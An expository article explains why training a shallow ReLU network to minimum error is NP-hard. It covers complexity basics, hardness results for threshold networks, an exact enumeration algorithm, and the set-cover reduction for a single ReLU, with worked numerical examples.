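# The NP-hardness of training a shallow ReLU network to global optimality

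## The training problem and what NP-hard means for it

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training it means choosing weights that bring its outputs close to the right answers on a given set of examples. A shallow ReLU network, one of the simplest kinds, has one layer of hidden units between input and output, and each unit applies the rectifier function, max(0, z). Finding the weights with the smallest possible training error for such a network is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no algorithm can do it quickly on every data set unless P = NP, which is an open question but which most researchers think is false. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (Manurangsi and Reichman, 2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one unit. Engineers still train ReLU networks every day, mostly with stochastic gradient descent, which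 changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error on some of the examples. This often works well, but it isn't guaranteed in general to find the best weights.

### The network and its training error

Write [z]+ for max(0, z). A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes an input x of d real numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant b (the bias) and outputs [w·x + b]+. Where w·x + b is positive the unit is active and behaves like an ordinary linear function. Everywhere else it outputs zero. A k-ReLU is a signed sum of k such units applied to the same input:

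f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ [wⱼ·x + bⱼ]+, with j running from 1 to k.

Some papers call this a depth-2 or two-layer network. Papers also differ on whether they include biases. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, by Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), sets every bias to zero, while Manurangsi and Reichman allow biases in the definition but drop them in the main proofs. The difference matters little, because a bias is just the weight on an extra input coordinate that equals 1 in every sample, and Manurangsi and Reichman show in an appendix that their hardness results still hold when the biases are free.

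Only the signs of the coefficients aⱼ matter in the optimisation, because a positive factor in front of a unit can move inside it. For any c > 0, c[z]+ = [cz]+, so 3[x − 1]+ = [3x − 3]+. We can therefore replace wⱼ by |aⱼ|wⱼ and bⱼ by |aⱼ|bⱼ, which leaves a coefficient of +1 or −1. (If aⱼ = 0, this sets the unit's weights and bias to zero, so the unit still contributes nothing and either sign works.) The sign has to stay outside because a rectifier's output is never negative. From here on, every aⱼ is +1 or −1.

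The training data are n samples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with a real number as its label. The training problem asks for the weights, biases and signs that minimise the total squared error

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Goel and colleagues divide this sum by n, which rescales the error and leaves the best weights where they were.

Complexity theory deals mostly in yes-or-no questions, so its version of the problem adds a target error θ to the input. The question is whether, given the samples, the number of units k and the target θ, there are weights with total error at most θ. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) states the problem in this form and allows any loss function that is zero exactly when output and label agree. An algorithm that finds the best weights also answers this question, since one can compute their error and compare it with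 θ, so if the question is NP-hard, the optimisation is too. The paper also assumes k < n. With at least as many units as samples, a network can fit any data perfectly, provided no input occurs twice with different labels, so the answer is always yes.

### From least squares to a non-convex error

A single unit without the rectifier is easy to train by the method of least squares. The error Σᵢ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² is a convex quadratic function of the weights, so all its partial derivatives are zero at the minimum. Setting them to zero gives a system of linear equations, one for each unknown, which elimination solves in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of d.

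Two samples are enough to show how a ReLU changes the training error. Let the input be a single number, leave out the bias, and take the samples (1, 1) and (−1, 2). A linear unit with weight w has error (w − 1)² + (−w − 2)², which has a single minimum of 4.5 at w = −½. For a ReLU the error is ([w]+ − 1)² + ([−w]+ − 2)². When w is positive, the output for the second sample is zero, so that sample contributes a constant 4 and the total is (w − 1)² + 4. When w is negative, the output for the first sample is zero, so that sample contributes a constant 1 and the total is 1 + (w + 2)². The error therefore has two local minima, 4 at w = 1 and 1 at w = −2, separated by a local maximum of 5 at w = 0.

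A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. The linear unit's error is convex, but the ReLU's is not, since it equals 5 between two points where it equals 4 and 1. When the coefficient is +1, only samples with positive labels cause this non-convexity. If the label is zero, the squared error is flat on the inactive side and rises on the active side, which is still convex.

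The point w = 1 is a local minimum because no small change in w lowers the error. The global minimum, where the error is lowest overall, is at w = −2. Gradient descent that starts at w = 0.5 with small steps converges to w = 1, where the error is four times the lowest possible. The hardness results concern only the global minimum. They don't establish how good a local minimum gradient descent will find on a given data set, or whether the gap between that minimum and the global one matters to anyone using the network.

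On each side of the ridge, though, the error is an ordinary parabola, and something similar holds in general. The activation pattern specifies, for every unit and every sample, whether the sample lies on the unit's active side. Once this pattern is fixed, every rectifier becomes either zero or a linear function. If the signs aⱼ are also fixed, the remaining problem is convex with linear constraints, and standard methods solve it efficiently to any desired accuracy. Manurangsi and Reichman use this fact in their training algorithm. But one unit and n samples can have as many as 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 100. The hard part of training is therefore the combinatorial problem of deciding which samples each unit should respond to.

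Error on the training samples is also different from error on new data, which is what a user of the network cares about. Froese and Hertrich describe the usual procedure as minimising training error in the hope that error on new data will also be low. Reaching the smallest training error is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on new data. Goel and colleagues point out that their hardness results still apply equally to the expected error over a whole population, because the population can be constructed to consist of exactly the training samples. For the same reason, the results bear on proper learning, in which the learner must output a network of the prescribed form.

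### P, NP and set cover

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length N, it takes at most about Nᶜ steps for some fixed c. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can verify. Every problem in P is in NP. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same.

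Set cover is a good example, and much of the theory of ReLU training starts from it. The input is a finite set U, a list of M subsets of U, and a number t. The question is whether some t of the subsets together contain every element of U. Let U = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and let the subsets be {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. For t = 2 the answer is yes, because the first two subsets cover U. Checking a solution like this is easy, but finding one is harder. A greedy rule that always takes the subset covering the most new elements starts with {2, 3, 4, 5} and then needs both of the others, for a total of three. Trying every combination works, but there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 subsets from 100, and about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 from 200.

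A reduction from problem A to problem B converts each instance of A, in polynomial time, into an instance of B with the same yes-or-no answer. For example, suppose a town wants to put cameras at t street junctions so that every street has a camera at one or both ends. Let U be the set of streets, and for each junction form the subset of streets that meet there. Every street has a camera exactly when the subsets for the t chosen junctions cover U. A fast algorithm for set cover therefore gives a fast algorithm for placing cameras.

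A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete, but it may lie outside NP and be harder still. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently introduced NP-completeness in 1971. Karp (1972), in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, used chains of reductions to show that 21 problems, including set cover, are NP-complete. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, credits that paper as the first to demonstrate how widely the concept applies. Researchers now know of tens of thousands of problems that all reduce to one another, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for the rest.

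Because reductions can be chained, one reduction from a problem already known to be NP-hard is enough to prove a new problem NP-hard. For the training problem, this means writing an arbitrary set cover instance as labelled samples with a target θ, so that some weights reach error θ exactly when t subsets cover U. The reduction must go in this direction, because translating training problems into set cover would show only that training is no harder than set cover.

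### What a proof of NP-hardness establishes

Given such a reduction, an algorithm that solved every instance of the training problem in polynomial time would also solve set cover, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time. So no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. That condition is still needed because P versus NP remains open, as Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, reported on 3 December 2026. The column was covering the proofs, released by Anthropic and OpenAI in November, that VP differs from VNP. These are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, and it is unknown whether the result helps with the original question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted the same day on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow firmly holds that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it.

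NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case, so one family of hard data sets is enough to make it true. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs use "pathological" training sets, built to encode a combinatorial problem, and do not rule out efficient algorithms for data with a helpful distribution or structure. The reduction does not show that a data set of photographs or house prices resembles an encoded set cover instance. NP-hardness also concerns how running time grows as inputs get longer, so it gives no running time for any particular data set.

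NP-hard problems are often easier in practice than worst-case theory suggests. In a later introduction to the 1972 paper, Karp called the success of many heuristics, methods that usually work but carry no guarantee, surprising and still a mystery. Fortnow similarly points out that solvers and neural networks could do perfectly well on the instances people care about even if P ≠ NP, and that P = NP could be true by way of an algorithm too slow to use. Worst-case complexity is still a useful measure because calling a problem easy on average requires specifying a distribution of instances, and there is no agreed mathematical description of typical training data for neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* report the common observation that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty unless one makes fairly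 specific assumptions.

### One ReLU on data it can fit exactly

An NP-hard problem can have easy special cases, and the training problem has an important one. Call the data realizable if some network of the given size fits every sample with zero error. For a single ReLU, Manurangsi and Reichman show how to decide in polynomial time whether the data are realizable, and how to find the weights if they are. Take the coefficient to be +1. A negative label then rules out a perfect fit at once, since the unit never outputs a negative number. Every other sample gives one linear condition on w and b:

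- if yᵢ > 0, then w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ;
- if yᵢ = 0, then w·xᵢ + b ≤ 0.

A positive output can come only from the active side, where the unit is linear, so the first condition has to be an equality. An output of zero requires only that w·xᵢ + b be zero or less. The result is a linear program, a system of linear equalities and inequalities that can be solved in polynomial time. For the coefficient −1, the same test applies with the sign of every label reversed.

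For the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with labels 0, 1 and 3, an exact fit by [wx + b]+ requires w + b ≤ 0, 2w + b = 1 and 3w + b = 3. The two equalities give w = 2 and b = −3, which also satisfy the inequality, so [2x − 3]+ fits all three samples. The labels determine which samples are active, so no search over activation patterns is necessary.

If the first label is changed from 0 to 1, the three conditions become equalities that contradict one another. The linear program then shows only that no perfect fit exists, and does not find the best imperfect one. The unit could leave the first sample on its flat side and fit the other two exactly, for a total error of 1, or stay active on all three and spread the error among them, as a least-squares line does, for a total of ⅔. One can compare every such option by hand for three samples, but with many samples in many dimensions, the labels no longer determine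 which samples should be active, and the number of patterns to compare can grow exponentially.

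## 1988 to 2018: Hardness for threshold units and an exact algorithm for ReLUs

Long before ReLUs became popular, computer scientists proved that training networks of threshold units is NP-hard. A threshold unit outputs +1 if w·x + b > 0 and −1 otherwise. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane (a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3), and the output depends only on which side of it the input lies. The labels are also +1 or −1, and the question is whether some choice of weights gives every sample its correct label. A linear program can answer this for a single threshold unit, just as it can find an exact fit for a single ReLU, but the problem becomes hard with more units.

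### Hardness for networks of threshold units

Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, proved the problem NP-complete when the network's wiring is part of the input. It stays NP-complete even if the network only has to classify two-thirds of the samples correctly. Judd also looked for easier cases among networks of bounded depth and unlimited width, using a graph that describes how the parts of such a network interact. Training takes polynomial time if this graph is close enough to a tree, but it is NP-complete even for some networks whose graph is a two-dimensional grid. The networks in Judd's main proof have irregular connections and need more hidden units as the number of inputs grows, which left open the possibility that small, regular networks are easy to train.

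In *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, Megiddo (1988) proved that a closely related problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given two finite sets of points P and Q, whether there are two hyperplanes such that every point of P lies on the chosen side of both and every point of Q lies on the other side of at least one. He proved this by a reduction from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list contains at least one true literal (a variable or its negation).

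The reduction stores the truth values in the hyperplanes' coefficients. The origin is placed in P, so we can scale the hyperplanes to u·x = 1 and v·x = 1, with P on the side where both products are below 1. Placing eⱼ/7 and −eⱼ/7 in P, where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, forces uⱼ and vⱼ to lie between −7 and 7. Placing eⱼ/6 and −eⱼ/6 in Q forces one of them above 6 and the other below −6. The sign of uⱼ can then represent the truth value of variable j. A clause of six literals corresponds to the sum of its six coefficients, with the sign reversed for each negated variable. This sum is below −36 if every literal is false and above 6 − 35 = −29 if at least one is true, so one more point in P, which requires the sum to exceed −30, enforces the clause. Since v represents the opposite assignment and must meet the same conditions, Megiddo starts from formulas that stay true when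 every variable changes its value.

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, proved hardness for a very small network at about the same time. It has two hidden threshold units, both connected to all d inputs, and one threshold unit as output. They also restricted the inputs to zeros and ones, which Megiddo's construction does not allow. Their reduction starts from set splitting: given a finite set and a list of its subsets, can we divide the set into two parts so that no listed subset lies entirely within one part? For a set with elements 1 to d, the samples are:

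- the origin, with label +1;
- for each element i, the point eᵢ, with label −1;
- for each listed subset, the sum of the points eᵢ for its elements, with label +1.

For example, the set {1, 2, 3} with the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3} gives six training points. The points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the label −1, and (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) have the label +1. Dividing the set into {1, 3} and {2} splits both subsets, and each part determines the weights of one hidden unit. The first unit has weight −1 for each element of {1, 3}, weight d = 3 for every other element, and bias ½. Its weighted sum, −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ + ½, is negative at the points for elements 1 and 3 and positive at the other four. The second unit, built from {2} in the same way, has the sum 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + ½, which is negative only at the point for element 2. Both units output +1 on every positive sample, and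 at least one outputs −1 on every negative sample, so an output unit that computes AND classifies all six points correctly.

Conversely, suppose two hidden units with an AND output classify every sample correctly. Assign element i to the first part if the first unit outputs −1 at eᵢ, and to the second part otherwise. If some subset of m elements lay entirely in the first part, the first unit would have wᵢ + b ≤ 0 for each element. Adding these inequalities gives Σwᵢ ≤ −mb. Since the origin has a positive label, b > 0, and so Σwᵢ + b ≤ (1 − m)b ≤ 0. The unit would then output −1 at the subset's point, contradicting that point's positive label. The same argument applies to the second part, so the division splits every subset.

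The output unit could compute something other than AND, so Blum and Rivest add three inputs and six more samples. On the new inputs, the positive points are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the negative points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). No single hyperplane separates the positive points from the negative ones, and no pair of hyperplanes confines all the negative points to one quadrant. The network can therefore classify the samples only by confining the positive points to one quadrant, which is the AND case.

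This hardness depends on the form of network chosen. Blum and Rivest also proved NP-completeness for a version of the network whose output unit computes exclusive-or and whose inputs take three values. But a single threshold unit can classify any samples that this network can if it also receives the products of pairs of inputs, and linear programming can train that unit in polynomial time.

### Why the proofs do not carry over to ReLUs

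With threshold units, training is a question about how hyperplanes divide a set of points. A ReLU also has a hyperplane, but on the active side its output grows with the distance from it. If we replace the two hidden units in the example with ReLUs that have the same weights and add their outputs, the sum is 1 at the origin, 5 at each of the other positive points and 3.5 at all three negative points. The weights that solved the threshold problem no longer give the positive points a common value, or even put them all above the negative ones. The converse argument also fails, because two ReLUs with opposite signs can cancel to zero at a point where both are active, so a good fit need not correspond to any division of the set.

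Blum and Rivest left open whether their theorem extends to smooth S-shaped units, called sigmoids, but expected that it would. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) explained that the answer depends on the sigmoid. With certain bounded sigmoids, a network can fit any data, so the question of whether it can fit a given dataset is trivial. These functions are highly artificial, but they show that hardness for one kind of unit does not imply hardness for another.

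DasGupta and colleagues proved NP-completeness for training a network with two continuous hidden units and a threshold output unit. Each hidden unit outputs 0 when its input z is negative, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is larger. This function equals [z]+ − [z − 1]+, so two ReLUs can reproduce it if they share weights and differ only in their biases. Ordinary training doesn't require the two ReLUs to share weights, though, so it can adjust each one separately to lower the error.

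*Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018) raises a similar objection to some later hardness proofs, which imitate threshold units by subtracting a shifted ReLU from another ReLU. Those proofs rely on a network in which each unit of the second hidden layer receives input from only one unit of the first. They don't establish whether adding the missing connections would make training harder, since there are more weights to choose, or easier, since the network can represent more functions.

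### An exact algorithm for shallow ReLU networks

Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, approached the problem from the other side and gave an algorithm that always finds the global minimum. They knew of no earlier algorithm that did. It relies on the fact that the error is convex once the signs and the activation pattern are fixed, and it tries every combination of the two:

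1. Choose a sign aⱼ, either +1 or −1, for each of the k units.
2. For each unit, choose a partition of the samples into an active and an inactive group that some hyperplane could produce.
3. Find the weights and biases with the smallest error, subject to wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ ≥ 0 for every sample i in unit j's active group and wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ ≤ 0 for every sample in its inactive group.
4. Repeat for every combination of signs and partitions, and keep the weights with the lowest error.

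Step 3 is a convex program, in which the network's output on sample i is the sum of aⱼ(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) over the units that are active on it. The method also works for any other convex loss. (The pseudocode printed in the paper adds up a separate loss for each active unit. That is a slip, because the paper's own definition of the problem applies the loss to the combined output, and a sample on which every unit is inactive still contributes to the error.)

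The result is a global minimum because the search includes the best network's combination of signs and partitions. For that combination, the best network's weights satisfy the constraints, so the convex program finds an error at least as low as that network's. The error can't be lower, because any weights that satisfy the constraints define a network with exactly the error that the program computes.

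The running time is the number of combinations multiplied by the time for one convex program. There are 2ᵏ choices of signs. A single hyperplane can partition n samples in d dimensions in at most about nᵈ ways, far fewer than the 2ⁿ subsets when d is small. Choosing a partition for each of k units gives nᵈᵏ possibilities. Each convex program has (d + 1)k unknowns and nk constraints, so it takes polynomial time, and the total is about

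2ᵏ · nᵈᵏ · poly(n, d, k).

For fixed d and k, this is polynomial in the number of samples, but the exponent grows quickly as d and k increase. With 1,000 samples and two inputs, one unit requires about two million convex programs and three units require about 8 × 10¹⁸. With ten inputs, even one unit requires about 2 × 10³⁰.

When there are few samples in many dimensions, it is better to ignore the geometry and try every subset of samples as the active group. This gives 2ⁿ partitions for each unit and 2ⁿᵏ for the network, whatever the dimension. For 100 samples, 2ⁿ is smaller than nᵈ once d exceeds about 15. Some of these subsets do not correspond to any hyperplane, but including them is harmless because any weights that satisfy their constraints still describe a real network. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and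 Niedermeier, 2021) credits Goel and colleagues with observing that this makes training fixed-parameter tractable in the number of samples, meaning that the running time is some function of n alone multiplied by a polynomial in the input size. The number of units k does not add a separate exponential factor, since the problem is only interesting when k < n.

### Three samples and one ReLU

A small example shows the whole search. Take the samples (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), so that the labels form a V, and train one unit [wx + b]+. In one dimension the hyperplane is a single point on the line, and the active side is everything to its left or everything to its right. Of the eight subsets of the three inputs, this excludes {1} and {0, 2} and leaves six. With the coefficient +1, the convex programs give these results:

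| Active inputs | A best unit | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | [x − 1]+ | 1 |
| 1, 2 | [x − 1]+ | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | constant ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 0, 1 | [1 − x]+ | 1 |
| 0 | [1 − x]+ | 1 |

When all three samples are active, the problem is ordinary least squares. The labels are symmetric about x = 1, so the best line is horizontal at their mean, ⅔, and the error is 1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = ⅔. With the coefficient −1, the output is never positive, so the best fit is zero everywhere, with an error of 2. After solving twelve convex programs, the algorithm returns w = 0 and b = ⅔.

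Gradient descent may end up somewhere else. The unit [x − 1]+ fits the samples at x = 1 and x = 2 exactly and misses the sample at x = 0 by 1. Change its weight to 1 + p and its bias to −1 + q, with p and q small. The unit remains inactive at x = 0, its output at x = 1 becomes [p + q]+, and its output at x = 2 becomes 1 + 2p + q. The total error is therefore

1 + [p + q]+² + (2p + q)²,

which is never less than 1. So [x − 1]+ is a local minimum, with an error half as large again as the best possible. To get from there to the constant ⅔, the unit has to become active at x = 0, and no small change of the weights does that. The exact algorithm isn't affected by this barrier because it solves a separate problem for each partition.

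With a second unit the fit is perfect, because [1 − x]+ + [x − 1]+ equals |x − 1|, which is 1, 0 and 1 at the three inputs. The algorithm searches up to 2² · 6² = 144 combinations of signs and activation patterns. For each combination, it solves a convex program with four unknowns and six constraints. It reaches zero error when both signs are +1, one unit is active only at x = 0 and the other is active only at x = 2.

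### Counting and listing the partitions

The running time depends on the number of partitions, and the original argument for that number has a gap. Arora and colleagues state that a hyperplane can partition n points in d dimensions in at most 2·C(n, d) ways, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from n. They then bound this by nᵈ for d ≥ 2. For d = 1 they give a separate algorithm, which guesses the pairs of neighboring samples between which the fitted function's slope changes. The formula happens to be right in the three-sample example, where 2·C(3, 1) = 6.

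*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023), which extends the method to some deeper networks, points out that the formula is not correct in general. It fails, for instance, when n = d. It also fails for the corners of a triangle in the plane, because a line can separate any of their eight subsets from the rest, but the formula gives 2·C(3, 2) = 6. The looser bound nᵈ = 9 still holds in this case.

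Arora and colleagues also give no way to list the partitions, which is a more serious omission for the algorithm. The book they cite for the number of partitions contains no method for listing them. Testing all 2ⁿ subsets would find them, but would take exponential time even in low dimension. An efficient method was known for points in general position, which roughly means that the points have no unusual alignments, but training data need not satisfy that condition.

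Brand and colleagues fill the gap with an idea from Megiddo's paper. Alongside the hardness proofs, Megiddo had shown that separating two sets of points by k hyperplanes takes polynomial time when k and d are both fixed. The proof replaces the infinitely many possible hyperplanes by a finite list of candidates. Suppose a hyperplane separates a group A of samples from the remaining group B. Among all hyperplanes that do so, look for one with the widest margin r:

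maximise r, subject to w·x + b ≥ r for x in A, w·x + b ≤ −r for x in B, and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every j.

Limiting the weights prevents r from growing without bound through rescaling. This is a linear program in d + 2 unknowns (the d weights, b and r), and it has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region. At a corner, d + 2 independent constraints hold as equalities. At least one of these fixes a weight at 1 or −1, so at most d + 1 come from samples.

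The algorithm can list the partitions without knowing A and B in advance. It goes through every choice of at most d + 1 samples, assigns each chosen sample to one side or the other, and adds enough equations of the form wⱼ = ±1 to make d + 2 in total. It also allows for the equation r = 0. Whenever the equations have a unique solution, it computes the sign of w·x + b for every sample and records the partition. This finds every possible partition, because each partition's widest-margin hyperplane is among the candidates. The number of choices is n^O(d), where O(d) means at most a constant times d.

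In the three-sample example, d + 2 = 3. Choosing the sample at x = 1 for the active side, the sample at x = 0 for the inactive side, and w = 1 gives the equations w + b = r, b = −r and w = 1. The solution has b = −½ and r = ½, so the boundary is at x = ½ and the inputs 1 and 2 are active.

With this procedure, the complete algorithm runs in time n^O(dk), up to polynomial factors. The constant in the exponent may be larger than in the original bound, but training still takes polynomial time for fixed d and k.

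### Whether the exponents are necessary

Both the number of units k and the dimension d appear in the exponent. Arora and colleagues knew of no result that ruled out a better dependence on k, and they asked whether, for fixed dimension, an algorithm could train to global optimality in time polynomial in both the number of samples and the number of units. Froese and Hertrich later showed that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, even for two-dimensional data.

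Arora and colleagues wrote that the exponential dependence on the dimension d cannot be removed unless P = NP, citing Blum and Rivest, among others. NP-hardness would rule out only a polynomial dependence. More importantly, the cited theorem is about threshold units. Goel and colleagues list Arora and colleagues' paper among several sources that credit Blum and Rivest with the hardness of training ReLUs, and say they cannot see how to derive it from the 1988 results, which apply to classification with two-valued units. Vu had proved a ReLU result in 1998, but only for networks whose coefficients are all positive. Training does become hard in high dimensions, as Manurangsi and Reichman proved for a single ReLU in 2018.

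## 2018: Encoding set cover as training data for one ReLU

When Manurangsi and Reichman posted their proof in October 2018, they knew of no earlier hardness result for a single ReLU. Their reduction starts from set cover, the problem of deciding whether t of M given subsets of a set U cover all of U. The account below follows the slightly shorter version of the proof in the 2020 paper by Goel and colleagues, which incorporated this work.

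### Samples as equations

The proofs for threshold units treated the samples as points that hyperplanes had to separate. Here it helps to treat each weight as an unknown and each sample as an equation. A sample with input x and label y gives the equation [w·x]+ = y. The weights may violate this equation, but the squared difference between its two sides is then added to the error.

If x consists of zeros and ones, w·x is the sum of the weights at the positions where x has a 1. For example, the input (1, 0, 1) with label 0 gives an equation that holds whenever the first and third weights sum to zero or less.

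The reduction also needs equations that contain constants, such as [1 + v]+ = 0. A unit without a bias has only weights, so Manurangsi and Reichman reserve one weight for each constant and add a sample that the unit fits exactly only when this weight has the right value.

### The four kinds of sample

A set cover instance consists of a set U, M subsets Tᵢ of U, and a number t ≤ M. The unit has d = M + 2 weights: one weight vᵢ for each subset Tᵢ, a weight w₁ that stands for the constant 1, and a weight wᵧ that stands for a small constant γ = 0.01/M². In the intended solution, vᵢ is −1 if the cover uses Tᵢ and 0 otherwise.

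The samples correspond to these equations:

- for each element u of U, an element sample: [w₁ + Σ vᵢ]+ = 0, where the sum runs over the subsets that contain u;
- for each subset Tᵢ, a subset sample: [wᵧ + vᵢ]+ = γ;
- one sample for the constant 1: [w₁]+ = 1;
- one sample for the constant γ: [wᵧ]+ = γ.

The training set has n = |U| + M + 2 samples, and the target error is θ = tγ². Constructing this instance takes polynomial time because the inputs contain only zeros and ones, and γ = 1/(100M²) is a fraction with few digits.

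With w₁ = 1, the equation for an element sample holds only if the weights of the subsets containing that element sum to at most −1. When wᵧ = γ, the equations for the subset samples hold only if every vᵢ is zero. No choice of weights satisfies all the equations, so the training problem is to find the weights with the smallest total error.

### From a cover to weights

Suppose t subsets cover U. Set vᵢ = −1 for these subsets and vᵢ = 0 for the others, with w₁ = 1 and wᵧ = γ. The unit then fits both samples for the constants. Every element belongs to at least one of the t subsets, so the sum in its sample is at most 1 − 1 = 0, and the unit outputs zero as required.

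The unit also fits the sample for each unchosen subset, since [γ + 0]+ = γ. For each chosen subset, the unit outputs [γ − 1]+ = 0 where the label is γ, which adds γ² to the error. The total error is tγ², so the weights meet the target.

### From weights to a cover

Conversely, suppose some choice of weights has a total error of at most tγ². Since t ≤ M, the total error is at most M · (0.01/M²)² = 0.0001/M³, and so is the error on each sample. The proof uses this bound in four steps.

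1. The weight w₁ is at least 0.9. If it were smaller, the sample [w₁]+ = 1 would contribute more than 0.1² = 0.01.
2. The weight wᵧ is at most 0.2/M. If it were larger, the output on the sample [wᵧ]+ = γ would exceed its label by more than 0.2/M − 0.01/M², which is at least 0.1/M. That sample would then contribute more than 0.01/M².
3. The subsets with vᵢ < −wᵧ cover U. Suppose they missed an element u. Every subset containing u would then have vᵢ ≥ −wᵧ ≥ −0.2/M. There are at most M such subsets, so their weights would add up to at least −0.2, and the sum in the sample for u would be at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The label is 0, so this sample would contribute at least 0.49.
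4. At most t subsets have vᵢ < −wᵧ. For each of them wᵧ + vᵢ is negative, so the unit outputs zero on the subset sample and the error there is γ². More than t of these errors would exceed the total of tγ².

So some collection of at most t subsets covers U, and the answer to the set cover question is yes. Together, the two directions show that training a single ReLU is NP-hard.

The same argument shows that the least total training error is t*γ², where t* is the size of the smallest cover. The weights built from that cover have this error. If other weights had a lower error, the four steps would produce a cover with fewer than t* subsets, which is impossible. An algorithm that finds the best weights therefore also finds a smallest cover, which consists of the subsets with vᵢ < −wᵧ. Later work used the proportionality between error and cover size to carry hardness of approximation over from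 set cover to training.

If some element belongs to no subset, no cover exists. The sample for that element then requires [w₁]+ = 0, which contradicts the sample requiring [w₁]+ = 1. Their combined loss is at least ½ for any w₁, far above any target θ, so the reduction again gives the correct answer.

### Why the error counts subsets

The reduction works because the error on a subset sample stops growing once the unit is inactive on it. With wᵧ = γ, the error on the sample for Tᵢ is

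([γ + vᵢ]+ − γ)², which equals vᵢ² if vᵢ ≥ −γ, and γ² if vᵢ ≤ −γ.

As vᵢ falls from zero, the error rises until it reaches γ² at vᵢ = −γ. It then stays constant, so weights of −γ, −1 and −1,000 all give the same error. In effect, each subset in use adds γ² to the error regardless of the size of its weight, and these errors sum to γ² times the number of subsets in use.

Weights between −γ and 0 incur less than the full penalty, but even if all M weights lay in that range, their sum would be at least −Mγ = −0.01/M. An element sample needs a total of about −1, so it can be satisfied only if at least one of its subsets has a weight below −γ and therefore incurs the full penalty.

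This cap on the error also makes the loss non-convex. The element samples have label zero and cause no difficulty by themselves, but the subset samples have the positive label γ, and the unit can be active or inactive on each of them. Matena and Raffel (2022), in *A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks*, describe the activation pattern at the optimum built from a cover. The unit is active on both samples for the constants and inactive on all the element samples. It is inactive on a subset sample exactly when the cover uses that subset, so finding the right activation pattern is the same task as finding the cover.

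The constant γ also has to be small for a second reason. If each chosen subset added too much error, violating an element sample, or the sample for the constant 1, would add less error than choosing another subset. With γ = 1, for instance, the weights w₁ = 0, wᵧ = 1 and vᵢ = 0 satisfy every equation except [w₁]+ = 1. Their total error is 1 however many subsets a cover needs. In their informal overview, Goel and colleagues prevent this by repeating the important samples so that violating them adds more error. The proof itself uses the small label instead and needs only one copy of each sample.

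### A triangle with three subsets

Let U = {1, 2, 3} and let the subsets be {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. No single subset covers U, but any two do. Since M = 3, γ = 0.01/9 = 1/900, and the reduction produces eight samples in five dimensions. In the table, the input coordinates correspond to w₁, wᵧ and the weights of {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, in that order.

| Sample | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
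| Element 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Element 2 | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Element 3 | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Subset {1, 2} | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 1/900 |
| Subset {2, 3} | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1/900 |
| Subset {1, 3} | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 1/900 |
| Constant 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Constant γ | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/900 |

With w₁ = 1 and wᵧ = γ, different choices of the three subset weights give these errors:

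| Weights of {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} | Elements whose samples fail | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| −γ, −γ, −γ | 1, 2 and 3 | about 2.99 |
| −1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 + γ² |
| −½, −½, −½ | none | 3γ² |
| −1, −1, 0 | none | 2γ² |

With only one subset, even the best value of w₁, ½, leaves an error of ½ + γ². The least possible error is 2γ², or about 0.0000025, which corresponds to the smallest cover, of two subsets. The answer is therefore no for t = 1, where the target is γ², and yes for t = 2, where the target is 2γ².

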